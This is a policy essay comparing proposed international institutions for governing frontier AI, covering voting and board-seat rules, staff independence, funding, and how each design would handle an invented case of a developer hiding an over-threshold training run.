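The heads of three leading AI laboratories have each proposed an institution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body that would be funded by industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a US federal agency with the power to block models. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an international forum under American leadership. The proposals differ considerably in how they could apply to a developer in another country.

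An industry body normally binds only the companies that join it, but a law can make membership compulsory. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation that brokers fund, and federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. A country could likewise require developers to join Hassabis's body before selling there. Without such a law, a Chinese laboratory would join only if it chose to or if its customers insisted on the body's approval. The body would have very good access to expertise, but like ICANN it would face criticism for taking money from the companies it judged.

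A federal agency would have much more power, at least over American developers. If the law covered every model sold in the United States, the agency could also keep foreign models off the market, as the Federal Aviation Administration can bar foreign airlines. It couldn't stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from training a model or selling it in Indonesia, and foreign governments would have no say in its decisions. Still, this proposal would add the most of the three to an international regime, because the IAIO can't certify the United States until the country has a federal regulator to audit.

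Altman's forum would work through governments. A foreign developer would have to follow the forum's rules if its home state joined and wrote them into law, or if members refused to buy from countries that stayed outside. Allies such as Japan and Britain might well join. China very probably would not join a US-led forum, for much the same reasons the United States has stayed out of an organisation in Shanghai. The forum might therefore cover the leading closed models but miss many of the best open-weight ones.

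The proposals are compatible. The industry body could write tests, the agency could enforce them in the United States, and the forum could persuade other governments to adopt them. But a company-funded body would have drafted the rules, and the US government would have approved them, before any other country could comment. Other countries could reasonably ask why they should accept the result.

### Who writes the first rules

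A small group of founders can agree quickly, but states that join later have to accept rules they didn't shape. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. The larger number of parties surely explains part of the delay, but the later round also covered services and intellectual property.

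Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan found a regime and base its hacking test on software that their own institutes already use. Brazil joins three years later and discovers that its developers can only run the test on an American cloud service. It must either pay for the service or lose access to the founders' markets. The founders did not mean to harm Brazil, but they chose the test without anyone from Brazil present to point out the problem.

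Latecomers may also face harder terms. China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and entered the WTO only in 2001, after accepting conditions that earlier members never had to meet. A government that expects similar treatment from an AI regime has a reason to help build a rival regime.

Trager and colleagues try to get the benefits of both approaches. They suggest that a core group with representatives from both frontier and non-frontier states should manage the negotiations, with input from every UN member. At the same time, a smaller set of states could start its own regime and expand it later. They add that the small regime could help the wider talks. A government holding out for better terms gains less from delay if the others can go ahead without it.

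The founders could also limit how long their first rules last. Cihon and colleagues mention sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation as ways to keep an institution from getting stuck. An AI club could put its standards to a new vote whenever its membership doubled, so that Brazil could try to replace the test. The old standard should stay in force until members agree on a new one. Otherwise a few states could remove a safety rule by dragging out the talks.

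Published conditions for joining would also help. If any state that passes the audit can join on the same terms as the founders, a sceptical government can at least see what it would have to do, and the founders can't change the requirements when a rival applies.

### Could it work without the United States or China?

A regime with the United States but without China would cover most of the leading closed models and much of the chip industry. It would be worth having because it could prevent some accidents and give defenders a few extra months. Whether it lasted would depend on continued US support, since US companies would soon complain that Chinese rivals were skipping the tests.

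A regime with China but without the United States would have roughly the opposite coverage, reaching many of the strongest open-weight developers but few of the companies that first develop a dangerous capability. It is also hard to imagine who would found it, because WAICO has the members but does not so far appear to want to police them.

Without either country, members would have to control products they don't build. They would have some leverage through the European market and through the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are essential to making the most advanced chips. But a threat by those two governments to help withhold chips from an uncertified United States would not be credible, because both rely on American military support.

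The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has operated since 1999 without the United States, China or Russia. It is a poor precedent for an AI regime without the two leading states, because each member of the treaty mainly promises to give up its own mines, and most members of such a regime would have no frontier models to give up. They could still do useful preparatory work by agreeing on a containment standard, running an incident registry and training auditors, all of which the larger powers could adopt later. But the companies in California and Hangzhou would remain almost as free as before to train and test models for their own use.

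An institution's legal form may affect whether the United States joins. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can usually enter an informal club alone. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept most of its obligations weak so that the president could accept it without the Senate. Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States later withdrew, even though every other country had accepted a weaker agreement to secure its membership. An AI club that needs the United States at the start should therefore make its safety rules strong enough to be worth keeping if a later president withdraws the country.

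## Board seats, voting and the permanent staff

Before joining even an informal club, a government will ask who sits on the board and how the board votes. In an IAIO, the board would approve standards and could withdraw a member's certificate. The United States is unlikely to join if countries without AI companies can outvote it on these decisions. Kenya and Brazil may reject rules that the United States and a few others wrote without them.

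Trager and colleagues accept that some states may need extra influence, even if this is less fair, because they may otherwise stay out of the regime. They list three ways to provide it: more votes, permanent board seats, and decision-making by consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states.

Governments had the same argument about nuclear technology. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how twelve countries negotiated a draft of the IAEA's statute in 1956. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then a major producer of nuclear raw materials, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them. American officials could say much the same today about the countries that build frontier AI. This is a good argument for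 giving those countries seats on the board, but not for giving them control of it.

### How the IAEA and ICAO fill their seats

The IAEA's board has 35 members. The IAEA statute guarantees seats to the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has none of those ten, its most advanced state also gets a seat. Wasil and colleagues count 13 guaranteed seats. A conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22 board members for two years, mostly by regional quotas. Each board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the 13 states with guaranteed seats cannot block those decisions on their own.

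The statute doesn't define "most advanced". In 1956 Egypt said that countries claiming this status should have to prove it. Mayhew recounts that in 1988 a working group tried six formulas for dividing the seats and concluded that no single factor would work. An AI body could use a published formula that combines computing power with independent test results. It should recalculate the ranking every two years, because the leaders can change much faster in AI than in nuclear power.

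ICAO's member states elect its Council every three years, in three parts. The rules reserve the first part for states of "chief importance in air transport" and the second for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities. The third part ensures that every major region has a seat. The ballot is secret, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the states voting.

An important state can therefore lose its seat. In 2022 Russia received 80 votes when it needed 86, while the ten states elected in the first part each received at least 147. FlightGlobal said the war in Ukraine was almost certainly the reason. Russia failed again in 2025, with 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). By then the Council had also condemned Russia for disrupting satellite navigation, which Russia denies, so the objections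 were partly about aviation.

Elections allow members to remove a state from the board if it endangers others. But a state with frontier developers might refuse to join an AI body that could vote it off the board over an unrelated war, and its developers would then not be bound by the body's rules. Guaranteed seats for such states seem better to start with, provided that members can suspend a state for serious violations. The IAEA's members can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it.

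The founders of an AI body should also keep its seat formula in rules that members can change by a vote, without ratifying a treaty amendment. ICAO's members signed an amendment in October 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40, but the last of the 128 ratifications it needed came only in June 2026. Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats on 20 November (allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*). A 1999 IAEA amendment is still not in force. Twelve IAEA members belong to no regional group, which leaves them without a normal route to an elected seat.

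### Chambers in forestry and consensus in finance

The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. If the economic chamber had 600 members and the social chamber had 200, each social member's vote would count three times as much as an economic member's. Timber companies therefore can't gain control by signing up more firms. Each chamber also splits its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries.

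Equal votes don't guarantee that every group will be satisfied. Greenpeace International left the Forest Stewardship Council in 2018, complaining that it did not protect forests consistently. Governments are also unlikely to let charities and companies hold most of the votes on a trade ban. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to technical experts and civil society groups as well as states. Those members could vote on standards, while only governments voted on penalties.

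FATF's members decide by consensus, but one objection doesn't necessarily stop a decision. According to press reports from 2018, Turkey was the only member still objecting when FATF agreed to put Pakistan on its grey list. This prevents a single ally from protecting a state that has failed to meet FATF's standards.

Strict consensus is riskier. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group whose decisions need every member's agreement. An AI body would have to update its standards often, and any member whose companies benefited from an old standard could block its replacement.

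### Forty members and four frontier states

Suppose an AI body has forty members. Four are frontier states, and under weighted voting each has 15 per cent of the votes. The other thirty-six share the remaining 40 per cent equally, or about 1.1 per cent each.

If each state has one vote and a simple majority decides, the 36 can impose any rule on the four. Requiring two-thirds of the states wouldn't help the four, because that takes only 27 votes.

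Requiring two-thirds of the weighted votes changes this. Any three frontier states have 45 per cent and can block a rule, and so can the thirty-six other states together. One frontier state and all thirty-six have only 55 per cent, so they can't pass a rule. But the four frontier states need only six of the others to pass one, and those six might all be close allies.

A double majority counts the two groups separately. Suppose a rule needs three of the four frontier states and 19 of the other thirty-six.

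| States in favour | One state, one vote | Two-thirds of weighted votes | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier states, all 36 others | Passes | Fails, with 40% | Fails |
| 4 frontier states, 6 others | Fails | Passes, with 66.7% | Fails |
| 3 frontier states, 19 others | Passes | Fails, with 66.1% | Passes |
| 2 frontier states, 33 others | Passes | Passes, with 66.7% | Fails |

The double majority requires the frontier states to win over at least half of the other members, which makes the rules much easier to defend as common rules. Its main drawback is that any two frontier states can block a decision, whereas under the weighted rule two would need help from four others. If the United States and a close ally were two of the four frontier states, they could stop any standard they disliked. Requiring support from only two frontier states would prevent this, but the same pair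 could then help to pass rules over China's objection, and China might refuse to join.

For ordinary standards, the double majority is probably the best of the three. A standard that most frontier states oppose would be very hard to enforce, and most of the other members would also be affected by it.

### Decisions that cannot wait

None of these voting rules suits an emergency. If an AI agent started attacking hospitals on a Friday night, forty governments might need days just to send instructions to their representatives. A double majority would also let two frontier states delay the response while their companies' models stayed on sale.

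The head of the permanent staff could instead have the power to order a temporary restriction, on the written advice of technical experts. Members would stop the sale of the model for up to 30 days, and the home state would have to isolate the copies under its control. The board would need a double majority either to cancel the order, which it could do at any time, or to extend it. If the board were divided, the restriction would therefore last until the order expired and then end.

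A mistaken suspension order could cost the developer and its customers a lot of money, but a month's delay in stopping a dangerous model could be much worse. The greater risk is that a government might press the staff to keep suspending a rival's product. The rules should therefore forbid a second order based on the same evidence and require the technical advice to be published once it is safe.

### Does an independent staff improve results?

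Giving the staff this much power makes sense only if governments can't easily tell them what to do. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them.

In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), Ranjit Lall, who also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, studied whether such independence matters. He compiled performance ratings for more than fifty international institutions, largely from donor governments' evaluations, and compared the ratings with measures of the staff's freedom from government influence. He also compared organisations that work on similar problems, such as the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization.

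Lall found that institutions performed better when their staff had more freedom in practice. The main threat to performance was governments using an institution for narrow national ends, and staff ignoring their instructions was a much smaller one. Formal guarantees of independence were a poor guide to how much freedom staff actually had. Staff gained that freedom partly through working partnerships with charities and other outside organisations, which then had a reason to defend them.

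Trager and colleagues cite Lall's book to support a permanent, independent secretariat. Lall's evidence suggests that writing independence into the founding agreement won't be enough. An AI body would also need allies, such as universities and security researchers who use its data and would protest if a government tried to suppress a report. This evidence is limited because donors may rate organisations highly for doing what donors want, and governments may interfere less with an institution that already works well.

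Formal protection can fail quickly, as it did at the chemical weapons agency. In 2002 its members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove the director-general, José Bustani, during his second term. The United States had accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contributions. He said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

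An AI body could appoint its head for a single seven-year term, so that the head would not need to please governments to win a second. The IAEA's director general serves four-year terms and depends on the board for reappointment. A higher voting threshold for dismissal would not have saved Bustani, because the majority against him was so large, but a tribunal hearing before the dismissal took effect might have.

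### Who pays

Governments can also pressure an institution by withholding money. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest donor when it announced in January 2025 that it would leave. The organisation then cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

Compulsory contributions are usually safer than gifts for particular projects, because a donor can use a gift to steer the staff's work. The IAEA divides its main costs among members using a scale based on the UN's scale. A member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the other members decide that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. This rule encourages payment, but a powerful state may care more about controlling the budget than about keeping its one vote.

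The IMO sets its members' contributions largely by the size of their merchant fleets, and an AI body could similarly set them by computing power. That would be fair in one sense, but the United States would probably pay most of the budget and could threaten to stop paying. Capping any one state's share at 15 or 20 per cent would reduce this danger, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year's work. With a cap, other members would have to pay more, so some would object.

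Charging developers for each certificate would raise money without asking parliaments for it, but an organisation that depends on those fees has a reason to issue certificates. A general levy on large data centres would be better, because the amount raised would not depend on whether anyone passed an audit.

### When the experts work for the companies

Companies can influence a governing body without having a seat on it. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that 31 per cent of national delegations at an IMO environmental meeting included business representatives, so a delegate who speaks for a government may work for a shipping company. AI companies would find it even easier to join delegations, because few governments have enough AI specialists of their own.

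Delegations should have to name anyone a developer employs or pays, and those people should not vote or negotiate penalties. Staff who join from a developer could stay out of decisions about that company for two years. They could also wait a year before joining a company they had judged.

Longer waiting periods will mean fewer good engineers apply, especially when companies pay much more. Disclosure also does little about an outlook that evaluators share with the companies. An evaluator who has spent ten years in AI laboratories may sincerely find the usual practices there reasonable and not ask whether a safer method exists. Hiring some staff from aviation safety, nuclear safety and computer security would help, though they would need time to learn how AI models work.

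### Deciding that a state has failed

At the IAEA, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the board. The board decides whether the state has broken its commitments, and if so it must inform all members and the UN Security Council. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran accused the agency of helping to justify the attack. Fair or not, the accusation shows that a technical finding can have consequences the inspectors don't control.

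Rivals may also try to influence the finding. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that Pakistan had stayed on FATF's grey list because of India's efforts. FATF had identified real weaknesses in Pakistan's rules, but the remark made it easier for Pakistan to dismiss the listing as political. China or the United States could likewise dismiss the withdrawal of an AI certificate if the other had lobbied for it.

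A better rule would let the auditors' conclusion stand unless the board rejects it by a double majority. China could then not have the United States found in breach just by collecting votes, because the auditors would first have to find a breach. The United States could not overturn such a finding with only one ally's support. The World Trade Organization has a stronger version of this rule, under which members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree not to.

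The accused state should not vote on its own case. The Chicago Convention already bars ICAO Council members from voting on disputes to which they are parties. In the forty-member example, an accused frontier state would need the votes of two of the other three frontier states and 19 of the 36 non-frontier members to overturn the finding.

This arrangement moves political pressure from the board to the auditors. A state could try to place friendly officials on the audit team or persuade the staff to soften a draft. The institution could choose auditors by lot from an approved list, leaving out nationals of the accused state and of its main rivals. It could also apply the same published criteria to every state and record any government that contacted the team.

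A state that loses its certificate should be able to appeal to independent judges, who could examine evidence that the board can't publish. The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments, which required consensus, so an AI body should let sitting judges stay until the board has chosen their successors.

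## Four complete designs tested on one violation

A regime's inspectors, board and penalties have to fit together. Inspectors who can enter any data centre gather better evidence than auditors who read a regulator's files, but the United States and China would admit them only if they trusted the board that receives the reports. Trade penalties also depend on trust, because a government that has to stop its companies from buying a cheap model will want to be sure that the finding against the model's home state is true.

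The following case is invented. A licensed developer rents 10,000 chips and tells its regulator that it is using them to serve customers. On 1 March it starts training a new model on them. After 60 days the run has taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold above which the developer had to notify the regulator. Staff then use the model inside the company. On 1 July an engineer who worked on the run decides to report it.

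By July nobody can prevent the training. Someone has to isolate the model quickly, look for copies and find out what it can do. Only a body with power over the company can order these steps. Deciding whether to punish the company or its government can take longer.

### An honest home state

In the first case, the home state has a medium-sized economy and its government knew nothing about the run. The state belongs to the regime in each design, and in the last design its government is also the one that backs the industry body. The times in the table are rough estimates.

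| Design | Who could find out | Who hears of it | What follows | Time to a penalty | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State certification (IAIO) | National regulator, from staff or the data centre's operator | The IAIO, then its members | Regulator punishes the company; auditors examine the regulator | Months | Few leave the home state |
| International inspectorate | Inspectors, from chip records or staff | The inspectorate's head and board | Regulator punishes the company while inspectors watch | Months | Foreign inspectors may see how the developer trained the model |
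| Club of aligned states | National regulator or allied intelligence services | Other members, in private | Regulator punishes the company; allies may delay chip sales | Months | Allies see a summary |
| Industry body | Evaluators inside the company, staff or rival firms | The body and its government | Fine, suspension or a ban on sales | Weeks to months | Specialists whom competitors help to pay see company records |

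In all four designs, the home government can isolate the model within days because it is willing to, but an agreed procedure would help. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, when bad data disrupted American radar and radio links in autumn 2026, more than 3,500 planes landed safely within four hours, and airlines cancelled or diverted international flights under standing protocols. An AI regulator could similarly decide in advance which machines to disconnect and who must be on site.

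The home state should keep its IAIO certificate, because its regulator dealt with the violation as soon as it knew. If a country lost its certificate whenever one of its companies broke a rule, governments would have a strong reason to hide violations. The auditors should still ask how the developer could train on 10,000 chips for two months without the data centre's operator reporting it. Members would also need a duty to tell the IAIO about any undeclared run within days, because the IAIO might otherwise learn of this one only at the next audit.

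An inspectorate would probably not refer such a case to the Security Council. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, without the government's knowledge. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country. This seems reasonable, since South Korea had reported itself and was cooperating, though critics suspected the board was favoring an American ally.

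The industry body has some advantages. Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage firm. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Their praise suggests that companies would join, but it is weak evidence that the body would be strict with them. Regroup Playbook reports that frontier laboratories have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. An evaluator with that access could have noticed the run in March if the developer had disclosed all its computing and not just the models it wanted tested.

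*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a different industry body, a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and organise peer review of incidents. The companies' own money would be at stake, so they would have a reason to expose a rival's undeclared run before it caused a large loss. They might be less keen to publicise a run that had done no damage, since bad publicity could hurt them all.

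### A home state that hides the run

Now suppose the government learns about the run in March and wants the model. It tells the regulator to keep no record and assures other countries that the chips are serving customers. The engineer cannot safely go to the regulator in July, so she contacts someone abroad.

IAIO auditors who sampled the regulator's files would find nothing. They would need their own channel for whistleblowers and the right to see a data centre's records when they receive a credible report. The operator's bills might show that customers had used very little computing in March and April, although the site had drawn full power. If the government refused to hand over the bills, the auditors could recommend withdrawing its certificate for refusing, without having to prove that the run took place. With a strict deadline, the trade penalties could begin before the end of the year.

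International inspectors have the best chance of confirming the engineer's story. They may already know the site, and they could ask to enter it within days. But they would have difficulty acting on the evidence, because the inspectorate relies on the Security Council for any penalty.

The outcome in a club depends on whether the home state is a member. If it is, its allies may settle the matter privately, partly to protect the intelligence sources that confirmed the run, and other countries might never hear about a model that could harm them. If the home state is not a member, the club could cut off its chip supply within weeks, but the rest of the world would have to rely on the club's account of what happened.

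They would have good reason to hesitate. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later, and their searches found no active nuclear weapons programme. The agency could not prevent the war, but it showed that an independent body can check a powerful government's accusation and find it false. A club that wants other countries to join its trade penalties needs a similar body to examine its evidence.

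The industry body fails in this case. Only the government can make the body's penalties compulsory, and the government is hiding the run. Evaluators inside the company may have seen everything, but the government could order them to keep quiet. If they obeyed, the body would keep listing the developer as a member in good standing, which would mislead foreign customers.

### What happens after a referral

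Trager and colleagues compared possible models for AI governance and rated the IAEA's enforcement as ambiguous, because the Security Council may not act on a referral. The three best-known cases went very differently.

Iraq is the most successful case. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in July 1991, and inspectors went on to dismantle its secret nuclear programme. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had imposed sanctions the year before and made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, so the referral added little pressure. Before the war, inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre without discovering the secret work, some of which took place on the same site.

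The inspectors did better in North Korea, but the Council did worse. In 1992 the inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board referred the case to the Council in April 1993. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

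Iran's secret programme came to light in August 2002. The board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December, 52 months after the exposure. Some of this delay was useful, because Iran suspended enrichment for part of it while Britain, France and Germany negotiated, which limited how much enriched uranium it accumulated. In the invented case, however, the developer finished training its model before anyone outside knew about it.

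A delay of 52 months would make an AI penalty nearly pointless. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year for that long, which is a bold assumption, it would fall by a factor of about 2,400. Another developer could then match the hidden model with less than 10²² operations. Open-weight developers would probably have published an equally capable model years earlier.

A permanent member of the Council can also use its veto to protect a friendly state. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem with a procedure called snapback. Any of the main parties could complain that Iran was breaking the agreement, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution,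 but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China rejected this as unlawful.

An AI inspectorate could use a similar rule, but the Council would have to adopt it and a list of penalties before anyone knew which state would break the rules first. Permanent members with their own AI companies would probably object.

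Without such a rule, better inspections would not help much. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a hidden run, but the Council has only a 10 per cent chance of imposing a penalty in time. The state then faces an 8 per cent chance of punishment, and perfect inspectors would raise that only to 10 per cent. If IAIO auditors had a 30 per cent chance of confirming the run, and members then enforced the trade penalties 60 per cent of the time, the state would face an 18 per cent chance of punishment. These figures are invented, but the IAEA's record suggests that the Council is often less reliable than the inspectors.

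### A home state too large to exclude

The hardest case is a developer in the United States or China whose government admits the run took place but refuses to act.

Under the IAIO plan, the state would lose its certificate, and members' laws would require them to stop buying its AI products. If the state were the United States, hospitals, banks and software companies worldwide would lose services they use daily. Many governments would change their laws rather than stop buying, which might hurt the regime's credibility more than it hurt US trade. The IAIO would therefore fail if this were its only penalty.

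Members could instead exclude only the developer that broke the rules. Other American companies offer similar models, so the ban would cost importers much less. Those companies would also gain customers and have less reason to lobby Washington for retaliation. This penalty might be enough for a company with large sales in Europe, but it would do little to one that earns its money at home. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that even if the United States enforced a ban on Chinese open-weight models, a vast home market would keep their developers in business.

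The inspectorate could only publish its findings, because both countries can veto sanctions against themselves. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions. The veto might make it a little easier for the two governments to admit inspectors, since an unfavourable report would embarrass them without leading to sanctions, but they would still worry about their companies' secrets.

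A club led by the United States would probably excuse the violation. The European Union did something similar in November 2003, when its finance ministers suspended disciplinary action against France and Germany, whose budget deficits had broken the EU's limit. Several smaller countries that had kept to the rules were furious, but France and Germany were too important to punish. If China were the home state and not a member, the club could withhold chips, but that threat would be weak because the United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons.

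The US government can punish an American developer faster than any other government can, so an industry body it backs could be very effective when the government is willing to act. But in this case the government refuses to act. Unless a law requires developers to belong to the body, the company could ignore a fine or leave the body.

Other countries would have reason to distrust such a body even when it worked. Mint points out that the US government made clear that Americans' access came first when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release at about the same time, and that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard this kind of "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than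 statutes or ordinary rules. A foreign government couldn't tell whether the industry body had cleared the hidden model because it was safe or because the developer had negotiated well.

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents would not fill this gap because it has no enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. It is better understood as a way to reduce dangerous misunderstandings. If China had learned of the run through its spies, for example, an early explanation from Washington might persuade Beijing that the model was not a weapon. But Washington might not consider an undeclared training run an incident.

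None of the four designs can force the United States or China to punish its own developer. The best available result combines a national regulator willing to punish the developer, international auditors who check that regulator, and targeted trade penalties for the developer if the regulator fails.

### Putting the two largest states in charge

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft agreement governed by an Executive Council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and it could admit other powerful states. The draft is more ambitious than a civilian safety regime because it would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

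The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Notifying the regulator would not have made the invented run legal, because it was 20 times over the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would also have been illegal. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. A developer would therefore find it hard to hide a two-month training run on 10,000 chips.

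The chip limit fits the ban quite well. At the speed assumed for the invented run, 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they could reach 10²² in about 19 days, so monitoring of smaller runs would be easier to evade. Better training methods would also make both thresholds less useful every year. The draft therefore restricts research on such methods and would have inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only approved ones. These restrictions go far beyond what the other designs require, and many scientists would object.

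The draft addresses mistrust by supporting each superpower's own efforts to check on the other, so neither has to rely entirely on a shared inspectorate. It openly accepts that this could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. If a smaller state hid the run, the Council could respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and members might eventually take other steps to disrupt the project. Two governments could act much faster than the Security Council if they agreed.

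If the United States or China hid the run, only the other would be strong enough to respond. The draft lists secret state-backed projects inside the agreement among the main threats to it, and warns that leaders might then consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says in its preamble that the treaty's stability depends on verifying every party's compliance.

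MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and sensibly propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. The full agreement makes sense mainly to governments that already see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. A government that only wants companies to test their products would find it far too burdensome. Smaller countries may also dislike a council that starts with two members, even if they share its aims.

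### Combining the designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would use its Secure Chips Agreement to back up an international agency. This repairs the inspectorate's main weakness, because if inspectors confirmed the hidden run, chip-producing states could stop sales without waiting for the Security Council. The threat would be serious for a medium-sized state that has to import its chips, but much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

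*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would deal with the danger before deciding on a punishment. Above a compute threshold, it would require audits of a developer's models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In July, the network could have told the developer to stop training while several institutes tested the model. The home state could enforce that order the same day if it was honest, but might ignore it if it was not. It would then be defying a specific safety order, which other governments would understand more easily than a dispute about old electricity bills.

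Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier AI development and deployment can be designed to allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The hypothetical run shows why a rule needs all three. The developer ignored its duty to report the run, so somebody had to compare its claims with records from the chips or the data centre. When the government joined the deception, the regulator's own checks became worthless, and only an auditor independent of that government could have exposed it.

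Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, a verification-based regime or an international monopoly is the most feasible way to govern AI. They find some policies worth having under any of the three. Two such policies for the invented run would be a register showing who has the 10,000 chips and a safe way for the engineer to contact someone outside her country. States could set up both before they agree on who should punish a violation.
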